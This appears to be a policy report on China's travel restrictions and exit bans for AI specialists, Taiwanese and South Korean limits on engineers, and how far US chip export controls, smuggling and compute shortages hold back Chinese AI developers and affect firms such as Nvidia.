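China is the clearest case. It reportedly requires some senior people at private AI companies to get approval before travelling abroad. Since September 2026, a published regulation has also let it bar citizens from leaving if they break its technology-trade rules. Taiwan requires some researchers to get permission before visiting China. South Korea mostly punishes people who take secrets with them and lets others leave freely.

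China's approvals and its regulation are separate, though news reports often mention them together. The government has published no text setting out the approvals, which apply to people who have done nothing wrong. The regulation is public, and its clause on technology applies only to someone who has broken a rule.

### Approval before travel

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring leading AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad. The agencies selected founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer, so two engineers on the same team could face different rules.

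China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies, whose employers often hold their passports. Nusca (2026) points out in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the focus on AI and the extension to private firms are new. In 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, the authorities had already advised top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans, though they did not necessarily need permission. An approval requirement is much stricter, because an official can refuse a trip or fail to answer in time.

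Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the report. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about this, and officials planned to add more people over time. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays that the measures are not a blanket ban on travel and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list.

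The stated worry is that technology and expertise will leak to the United States. Restricting relatives' travel probably helps because an engineer whose family stays behind has a strong reason to return. An engineer's teenage child may therefore need a government agency's consent for a school trip abroad.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Most other outlets that carried the story were repeating Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. Still, the two reports, four months apart, are consistent with each other. Nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval, and Bloomberg's May report gives no legal basis for the requirement.

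The missing legal basis affects whether border officers can stop someone from leaving. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains how this works for public officials, who have long needed their employers' permission to travel. Failing to get it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers can stop an official only if a competent authority has formally imposed an exit restriction and notified them. If the same distinction holds for a DeepSeek engineer, she could board a plane without approval, but she might face a formal ban or lose her job afterwards.

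### The 2026 exit and entry regulation

According to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted the regulation on July 22, 2026. It published the 19 articles on July 31, and they took effect on September 15. Most of the articles cover subjects unrelated to AI, such as travel warnings, visa fraud by foreigners and the agencies that help people emigrate.

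Article 4 contains the exit bans. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which prints the official Chinese text beside an English translation, gives three grounds:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
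| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once a diplomatic mission or other body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other relevant State Council departments | None stated |

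A Chinese engineer who commits a security offense in California therefore faces an exit ban of at most three years under this article, counted from the day he returns. An engineer in Shenzhen who emails restricted code to a startup in Toronto without a license faces an exit ban with no stated end, which the authorities might lift after a month or keep for a decade. This second kind of ban requires neither a conviction nor a court order. A ministry only has to decide that the engineer broke a relevant rule and that the breach "may" endanger industrial or technological security.

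But the technology ground does require a breach. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not restrict someone solely because of his occupation or employer. Bloomberg's sources say agencies select people by their importance to the country, which is roughly what Song and Guan rule out, so the technology ground can't authorize the approvals.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the technology ground for a ban itself concerns a kind of security, a ministry could invoke this exception in many of the cases where an AI researcher would most want an explanation. Border officers then tell the traveler only what the ministry's instructions contain. ChinaTechNews'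 *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that people often discover a ban only when they try to leave.

Article 3, a less noticed provision, requires travelers to give true reasons for their trips and lets officials ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Officials can stop anyone who makes a false statement from leaving. An engineer who says he is going on holiday to Singapore but has a job interview there could be refused exit, even if he carries no secrets.

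### What the older law already allowed

Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, says the regulation expands the circumstances in which China can stop its citizens from leaving. Song and Guan say it builds on existing law and creates no general system of exit approval. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the existing law was already very broad. Under Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, a State Council department can bar any citizen from leaving if it decides that their departure may endanger national security or interests, without having to find that they broke a rule.

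The conditions in the new Article 4 therefore protect people less than they appear to, because a ministry that cannot show that an engineer violated the technology-trade rules can still use the 2012 law. The regulation does require written reasons, which is an improvement, at least formally, for people outside the exceptions.

Both provisions apply to Chinese citizens. China does not recognize dual nationality, so a citizen who settles in Canada and voluntarily becomes Canadian automatically loses Chinese nationality. She could still be stopped from leaving China after a visit, however. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by a Japanese organization that advises exporters on security controls, notes that the 2012 law also lets officials stop a foreigner from leaving if she is a criminal suspect or if another law or regulation bars her departure. This could include a foreigner suspected of breaking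 China's export controls.

Exit bans are common in China. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group based in Spain, counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. Most presumably arose from debts and ordinary lawsuits, and the number of AI researchers barred from leaving can't be estimated from this figure.

### The government's reply

China's National Immigration Administration denies that it has tightened ordinary travel, saying that tourism, family visits, study and business trips will go on as before. The state newspaper Global Times reported this in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) on the day the regulation took effect. The week before, the internet regulator had similarly said that the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according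 to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Officials justify the technology clause by saying that some people have illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving the country, in a government question-and-answer document reposted by Zhitongcaijing (2026).

The official account is broadly right for tourists, since nothing in the technology clause lets officials stop them from travelling just because the government would prefer them to stay home. For AI researchers, it leaves out the most important thing, the unpublished approvals, which are outside the regulation. It also depends on officials using vague terms with restraint. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the relevant categories "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will know how China uses them only once there are cases (*China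 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

An unnamed professor at China's police university complained to the Global Times of a double standard, and other experts the paper consulted pointed out that the United States can refuse someone a passport if their activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The Supreme Court upheld a similar use of this power in 1981 against a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. But there is no sign that American officials have used it to keep an AI researcher at home. Under the "US persons" rule, an American chip engineer may need a license to service a factory in Wuhan, but the rule doesn't stop her from traveling there.

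### The Manus case

The best-documented exit bans in the AI industry predate the regulation. They concern Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In the summer of 2025, a few months after launching Manus, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December, Meta bought the company for about $2 billion and said it would close the remaining Chinese operations.

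Chinese officials quickly opened a review. They noted that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that officials questioned the two about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country.

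On April 27 the commission prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that this was the first time Beijing had forced companies to undo a completed cross-border AI acquisition. Meta did not contest the order. By June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since Meta took over.

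Manus has been independent again since the start of September. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) lists Xiao and Ji among the founders back in control and describes the company's ownership as unresolved. It is not publicly clear whether the two can travel. In mid-August, The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* still described Beijing as "keeping its founders".

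The bans gave Beijing a lot of leverage with little effort. A Chinese agency has limited power over a Singapore company owned by an American one, but much more over two Chinese citizens who are in the agency's offices. If the founders had stayed in Singapore, Chinese border officers could not have stopped them, although Beijing could still have acted against the company's remaining assets in China.

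Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's headquarters test, Manus counted as American once Meta was its ultimate parent, but Beijing gave more weight to where the team and the technology had come from.

### When a company moves abroad but its technology is Chinese

China can also hold on to such companies through its *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies, and exporting the restricted ones requires a license. The exporter first applies to its provincial commerce department, which has 30 working days to respond. It cannot begin substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer until it has a letter of intent from the department, and it needs the license itself once the contract is signed.

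China's government added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and recommendation systems, to its list of restricted exports in August 2020. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok did not operate in mainland China, but ByteDance's engineers there had developed its algorithm, so the revision gave Beijing a say in the sale.

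Under China's technology-trade regulations, an export is a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it by way of trade, investment or cooperation. It can take the form of a patent assignment, a trade secret or technical help. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has developed restricted speech-synthesis software and its founder sets up a new parent company in Singapore. The catalogue can then matter at several points:

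- When the Hangzhou company hands its code to the Singapore parent, it exports the technology, even though the same people own both.
- If some engineers stay in Hangzhou and keep sending improvements, each transfer may need to be covered by a license too.
- If an American company later buys the Singapore parent and wants the remaining Chinese patents and know-how, moving them out is another export.

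If the founder moved without the license, the company's new Singapore address doesn't undo the breach. Before September 2026, the breach might have led to a fine or, in a serious case, prosecution. Now it can also support an exit ban under Article 4 the next time she visits her parents. Song and Guan advise companies to check the technology-export rules before they relocate a core team or sell control to a buyer who will take technological assets abroad. They also say that cloud storage, remote access or a conversation might count as a transfer.

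The catalogue is much less able to restrict technology that a team creates from scratch after the move. If the founder's engineers write a new system in Singapore without using the old code or trade secrets, they have exported nothing from China. In practice, it is hard to prove that the same people started afresh.

It is unclear how far any of this applied to Manus. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports. The April order relied instead on the measures for security review of foreign investment, as PPC Land explains, so Beijing never had to settle publicly whether the export rules applied. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and it isn't obvious which entry in the catalogue would cover the agent.

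Founders who want to move as Manus did now face another check. Yeni Şafak's *Beijing tightens outbound investment rules with security focus* (2026) reports that a regulation in force since July 1 gives the authorities broader powers over Chinese investments abroad, including the power to review them for national security.

### Taiwan's limits on engineers

Taiwan's government is less concerned about its engineers leaving than about where they go. Its Mainland Affairs Council has also warned that the Chinese exit regulation could increase the risk of exit bans for Taiwanese chip workers on the mainland. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office denied this.

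Taiwan's travel restriction is fairly narrow. Under amendments that the legislature passed in May 2022, people who work on "national core key technologies" need approval to visit China if the government has commissioned, subsidized or invested in the work above a set level. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the job. Going without approval carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $60,000 to $300,000. The list of core technologies includes making chips at 14 nanometers or finer, but an engineer on a privately funded project at TSMC would generally not need approval.

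The criminal penalties cover more people. Taking trade secrets in a core technology for China's benefit carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. Prosecutors have also used the core-technology protections in a case unrelated to China. In August 2025 they charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which they said a former TSMC engineer had obtained to help Japan's Tokyo Electron.

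Taiwan's limits on ordinary recruitment target recruiters rather than engineers. A Taiwanese engineer who takes no secrets can usually still accept a lawful job offer from China. Chinese companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, and people who run an unauthorized one can go to prison for up to three years. In 2021 the labor ministry told recruitment firms to take down advertisements for jobs in China. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said in March 2025 that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers illegally. It accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of hiding behind a company registered in Samoa. The bureau had investigated about 100 such cases since the end of 2020.

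### South Korea's limits on engineers

South Korea has no general rule against working for a Chinese chipmaker. It designates "national core technologies", many of them in memory chips and displays, and punishes anyone who leaks them abroad with at least three years in prison. Offenders can also be fined up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million), a limit raised from 1.5 billion in July 2025. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that he intended it. A separate 2022 law sets a minimum sentence of five years for leaking a more sensitive group of technologies.

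The 2022 law also lets companies designate key specialists and sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors for a set period. A company with serious grounds to fear a leak can ask the government for information on a designated specialist's travel in and out of the country. This is the closest South Korea comes to China's approvals, but a Samsung engineer doesn't need an official's consent to go to Shanghai. The justice ministry can also stop people under criminal investigation from leaving, generally for a month at a time, though this applies to suspects in all sorts of crimes.

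South Korea has brought more serious cases involving China than Taiwan has made public. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that had hired him. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung executives and engineers, over a later generation of the same technology. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand before he left. Prosecutors can show handwritten notes to a court, unlike knowledge that an engineer keeps only in memory.

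## How far do the chip controls hold back Chinese AI developers?

Recent estimates suggest that the United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, but that its best models are only six to nine months ahead. It is harder to tell how much of either gap the controls caused, because Chinese AI companies also have less money, and some use smuggled or rented chips and learn from American models.

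### Estimating a data center from its cooling towers

No official count of China's AI chips exists, so researchers work from satellite images, customs records and sales estimates. Two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI hardware, studied one of the best-documented sites, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Their paper, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that the campus has about 7 percent as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

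A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so its cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images, noted the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, and worked out how much heat the units could remove. They left out one of the campus's three zones, which had too few cooling towers for AI servers. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Signs that three of the buildings were in use included water vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghost images around moving fans.

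They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales over time, assuming that chips enter use four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch compares chips in H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as about 0.76 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.5. Horinger's total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

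The second step is weaker than the first, because satellite images can show cooling towers but not the chips in a rack. Even so, the top of the range is only about 12 percent of the figure Cottier and Bye used for Colossus 2. That site has since grown. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a data page updated on November 27, lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents there, which would put Horinger at 5.5 percent of that total. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December, and a fifth should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

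### China's chips and Huawei's output

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, which Dan Wang also gives in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

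Epoch calculates each country's share by where chips are located, not who uses them. A chip that ByteDance rents in the United States counts as American, so Chinese developers can use more computing power than China's 10 percent share.

China seems to be short of AI chips rather than buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives China's data-center capacity as more than 24 gigawatts and projects 56 gigawatts for the United States by the end of the year. On those figures, China has over 40 percent as much data-center capacity as the United States, but it has only about 14 percent as much AI computing power. The comparison is loose, since the capacity figures include ordinary data centers and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

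China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output would provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, slightly less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures leave out other Chinese companies that make AI chips.

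High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch's best guess at this year's output, by source of memory, is:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | High-bandwidth, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, Chinese | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, smuggled | 80,000 |

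About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei has also relied on foreign processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without its stock of processors made by TSMC. SMIC can make replacements, but without extreme-ultraviolet machines it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch projects that if Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

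### Running models on Huawei's chips and training them

Chinese developers are using the chips that Huawei does make. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese-made chips have started to run popular models for users and are beginning to be used for training.

Serving users is easier than training a model, because separate groups of chips can share the work, while a software fault can hold up an entire training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

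Some training has nevertheless moved to Chinese hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this and other such claims are plausible. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of what developers reveal about their chips, found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, whose training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports often say that DeepSeek trains on Ascend too, but the company has not confirmed this in its technical reports. A developer's silence about its chips is weak evidence either way, because the survey found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Chinese companies also have a reason not to disclose Nvidia chips that they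 may not be allowed to have.

### Six to nine months behind

Wang says American laboratories lead by six to nine months. A group of senators cited estimates in the same range in a letter to the Commerce Department on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). These estimates are probably not independent. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more".

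The usual measure of the gap is the number of months between an American model first reaching a certain test score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch calculated this using an index that combines many tests, and found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The method covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that American laboratories have built but not released. A seven-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

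Chinese developers are less far behind than one would expect from the difference in computing power. The computing power used to train leading models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year for much of the past decade. At that pace, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months behind if nothing else mattered. This estimate is rough because a country's total stock of chips doesn't determine the size of its largest training run.

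Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by using their chips more efficiently and perhaps also by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts do not think this is the only reason the gap has narrowed. American companies are now trying harder to prevent distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists this crackdown, export controls and immature Chinese chips as reasons why the gap may reach nine months.

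Chinese developers often say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation. At a conference in Beijing a month later, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Lin said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while American laboratories could devote a great deal of theirs to research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes such views as more down-to-earth than the popular idea that China is about to pull ahead.

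Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but the V3.2 report is more persuasive than an interview because DeepSeek was admitting a weakness in its own product. Money also matters more than Liang suggested. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably still have fewer chips than American ones.

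### How many restricted chips have reached China?

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have very wide ranges. In a 2025 publication from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In April 2026 Epoch estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

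Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (December 2026) that their data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, or perhaps 750,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. Either number would be well above Epoch's median estimate, but the two estimates cover different periods.

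Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Customs records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference is large.

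Court cases establish much less about the scale of smuggling. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. That October, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and export offenses in a case that, according to the Justice Department, involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch's median estimate. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which allegedly went on to China. These charges are accusations, and the indictment does not name Super Micro itself as a defendant.

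### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over servers that may have left Malaysia, rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. Those rentals were generally lawful at the time; the suspicion is that some of the chips themselves went to China.

EconoTimes reports the Justice and Commerce departments' account of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The public statements from Washington, Singapore and Malaysia describe inquiries but announce no finding that Megaspeed diverted chips.

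Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that he stepped down after revelations of extramarital affairs, including one involving a suspected Chinese spy. The Associated Press wrote that the resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported that Beijing rejected the spying allegations. The resignation is not evidence that Huang or Nvidia knew of any diversion, and the Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues described Huang as "back in the chair", apparently at Nvidia.

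The government's handling of the case is also in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. Senior House Democrats asked Lutnick to tell them by December 1 whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry.

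### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or build up its chip industry?

Supporters of the controls think the shortage of chips slows Chinese AI now and will slow it more as models grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch's figures, which put three million H200s at more than three times Huawei's output this year. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Huawei produces 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, because Huawei would then need only about a thirteenfold increase to reach half of Nvidia's current output. The Council's claim makes Huawei look weaker than it is, though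 Huawei is very unlikely to achieve even a thirteenfold increase by 2027.

The controls may matter more for how widely China can use AI than for how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that a country with ten times the computing power can run many more AI workers, even if both countries have equally good models. On this view, a lag of a few months in test scores doesn't reflect most of the controls' effect, and complaints like Lin's about serving customers are to be expected. But the argument applies mainly to data centers that Chinese companies run or rent. Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. For example, a company in Frankfurt can run a Chinese model's published weights on its own Nvidia chips, so the developer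 doesn't need any there.

Critics say the controls have given Huawei a protected home market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how export controls and pressure on Chinese buyers to use local chips pushed the company toward large systems that join many weaker chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Critics can also point to the growing use of Chinese chips that Hugging Face describes.

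The Huawei executive's claim looks wrong as of 2026. Huawei would hardly need stockpiled Korean memory if it had overcome the restrictions, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company can't make enough chips for China. The weaker claim, that the controls have strengthened China's chip industry in the long run, is more plausible. Developers who have to make their models work on Ascend find and report faults in Huawei's software, and a guaranteed market justifies new factories. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and has itself kept Nvidia chips out of the country, so Huawei would have had some protection even without the controls.

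Both effects can occur at once because restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can supply. Supply currently limits Huawei's sales. As long as Huawei sells every chip it makes, letting Nvidia sell more H200s to China would add to Chinese computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. The case for selling American chips to keep China dependent on them would be stronger if Huawei had unsold chips.

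Huawei's output in 2027, after the foreign stockpile has gone, will therefore be a useful test of the controls on memory and machines. If it falls toward 1 percent of Nvidia's, the controls are working as intended. If Chinese memory makers make up the shortfall and output grows faster than Epoch projects, the critics' case will be much stronger, though it would still be hard to tell how much of the growth Beijing's subsidies would have produced without the controls.

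Developers' choice of chips would also be useful evidence if Beijing let in all the H200s that American licenses allow. If Alibaba and DeepSeek moved their training back to Nvidia, that would suggest they had used Huawei's Ascend chips only because they had to. If they stayed with Huawei at similar prices, the controls would have helped create a lasting competitor.

The rental limits offer a test of the other reading. Large providers abroad must have licenses by February 17, 2027, to keep serving big Chinese customers. If a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back, models trained after that date should fall further behind, and companies that relied heavily on foreign data centers, such as ByteDance, should lose more ground than Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Zhipu is already hard for supporters of the controls to explain. Everlyn and colleagues count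 its GLM 5.3 among China's most striking recent models, although it isn't clear which chips trained it. If all Chinese developers fell further behind at once in 2027, the cause would also be unclear, because American companies are cutting off distillation at the same time.

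## Which other firms and countries bear the cost?

Nvidia and AMD lost money on chips they had built for China, but they could sell most of their later output to other customers. Data-center companies in Southeast Asia, such as those in Johor, are in a worse position because they can't move their buildings and many had counted on Chinese tenants.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its total. After the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia's next quarterly report put three figures on the damage:

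- a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and for supplies it had committed to buy
- $2.5 billion of H20 sales that it could not complete before the quarter ended
- about $8 billion of sales that it expected to lose in the following quarter

Adding these figures together would not give the total loss, because the first is a cost and the other two are revenue, from which Nvidia would still have had to pay for making the chips.

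Nvidia redirected very little of the H20 stock. In the following quarter it sold $650 million worth to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. Customers who could buy an H200 had little reason to buy the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately made slower.

Factory capacity is much easier to redirect. Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter, yet its total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion. As long as Nvidia can sell everything TSMC makes for it, it can use the capacity that would have gone to Chinese orders to make chips for other customers, so the lost Chinese sales overstate what the controls cost the company. They could understate the long-run cost if Chinese developers get used to Huawei's chips and stay with them.

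China's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue collapsed after the controls began, mainly because the rest of the business grew so fast. Nvidia said the share was 20 to 25 percent before the controls. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, it was about 2 percent. Data-center revenue in the last full fiscal year before the controls was $10.6 billion, so China accounted for $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October 2026 quarter alone were about as large, at $2.4 billion.

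AMD had a smaller version of the same problem with the MI308, its chip for China. It took a write-down of about $800 million in 2025 and estimated that the restriction would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. After it received some licenses, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed $360 million of the write-down, almost half.

The November 2026 rule has disrupted sales to Southeast Asia as well. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order. The sellers can probably find other buyers, but the customers may be left with empty data halls.

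### What a data center must find out about its customers

The rule requires data centers to run ownership checks that go further than its headquarters test. A provider has to look for a Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake, even though that stake alone would not trigger the license requirement.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor. The provider would need to learn:

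- where the company's management actually works
- who owns it, and who owns those owners, up to the ultimate parent
- whether it will resell the computing power, and to whom
- how much the same customer already rents at linked sites

A certificate of incorporation isn't enough to answer the first question. ByteDance's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands. The answers can also change during a contract if a Chinese company buys the customer or the customer takes on a Chinese subtenant.

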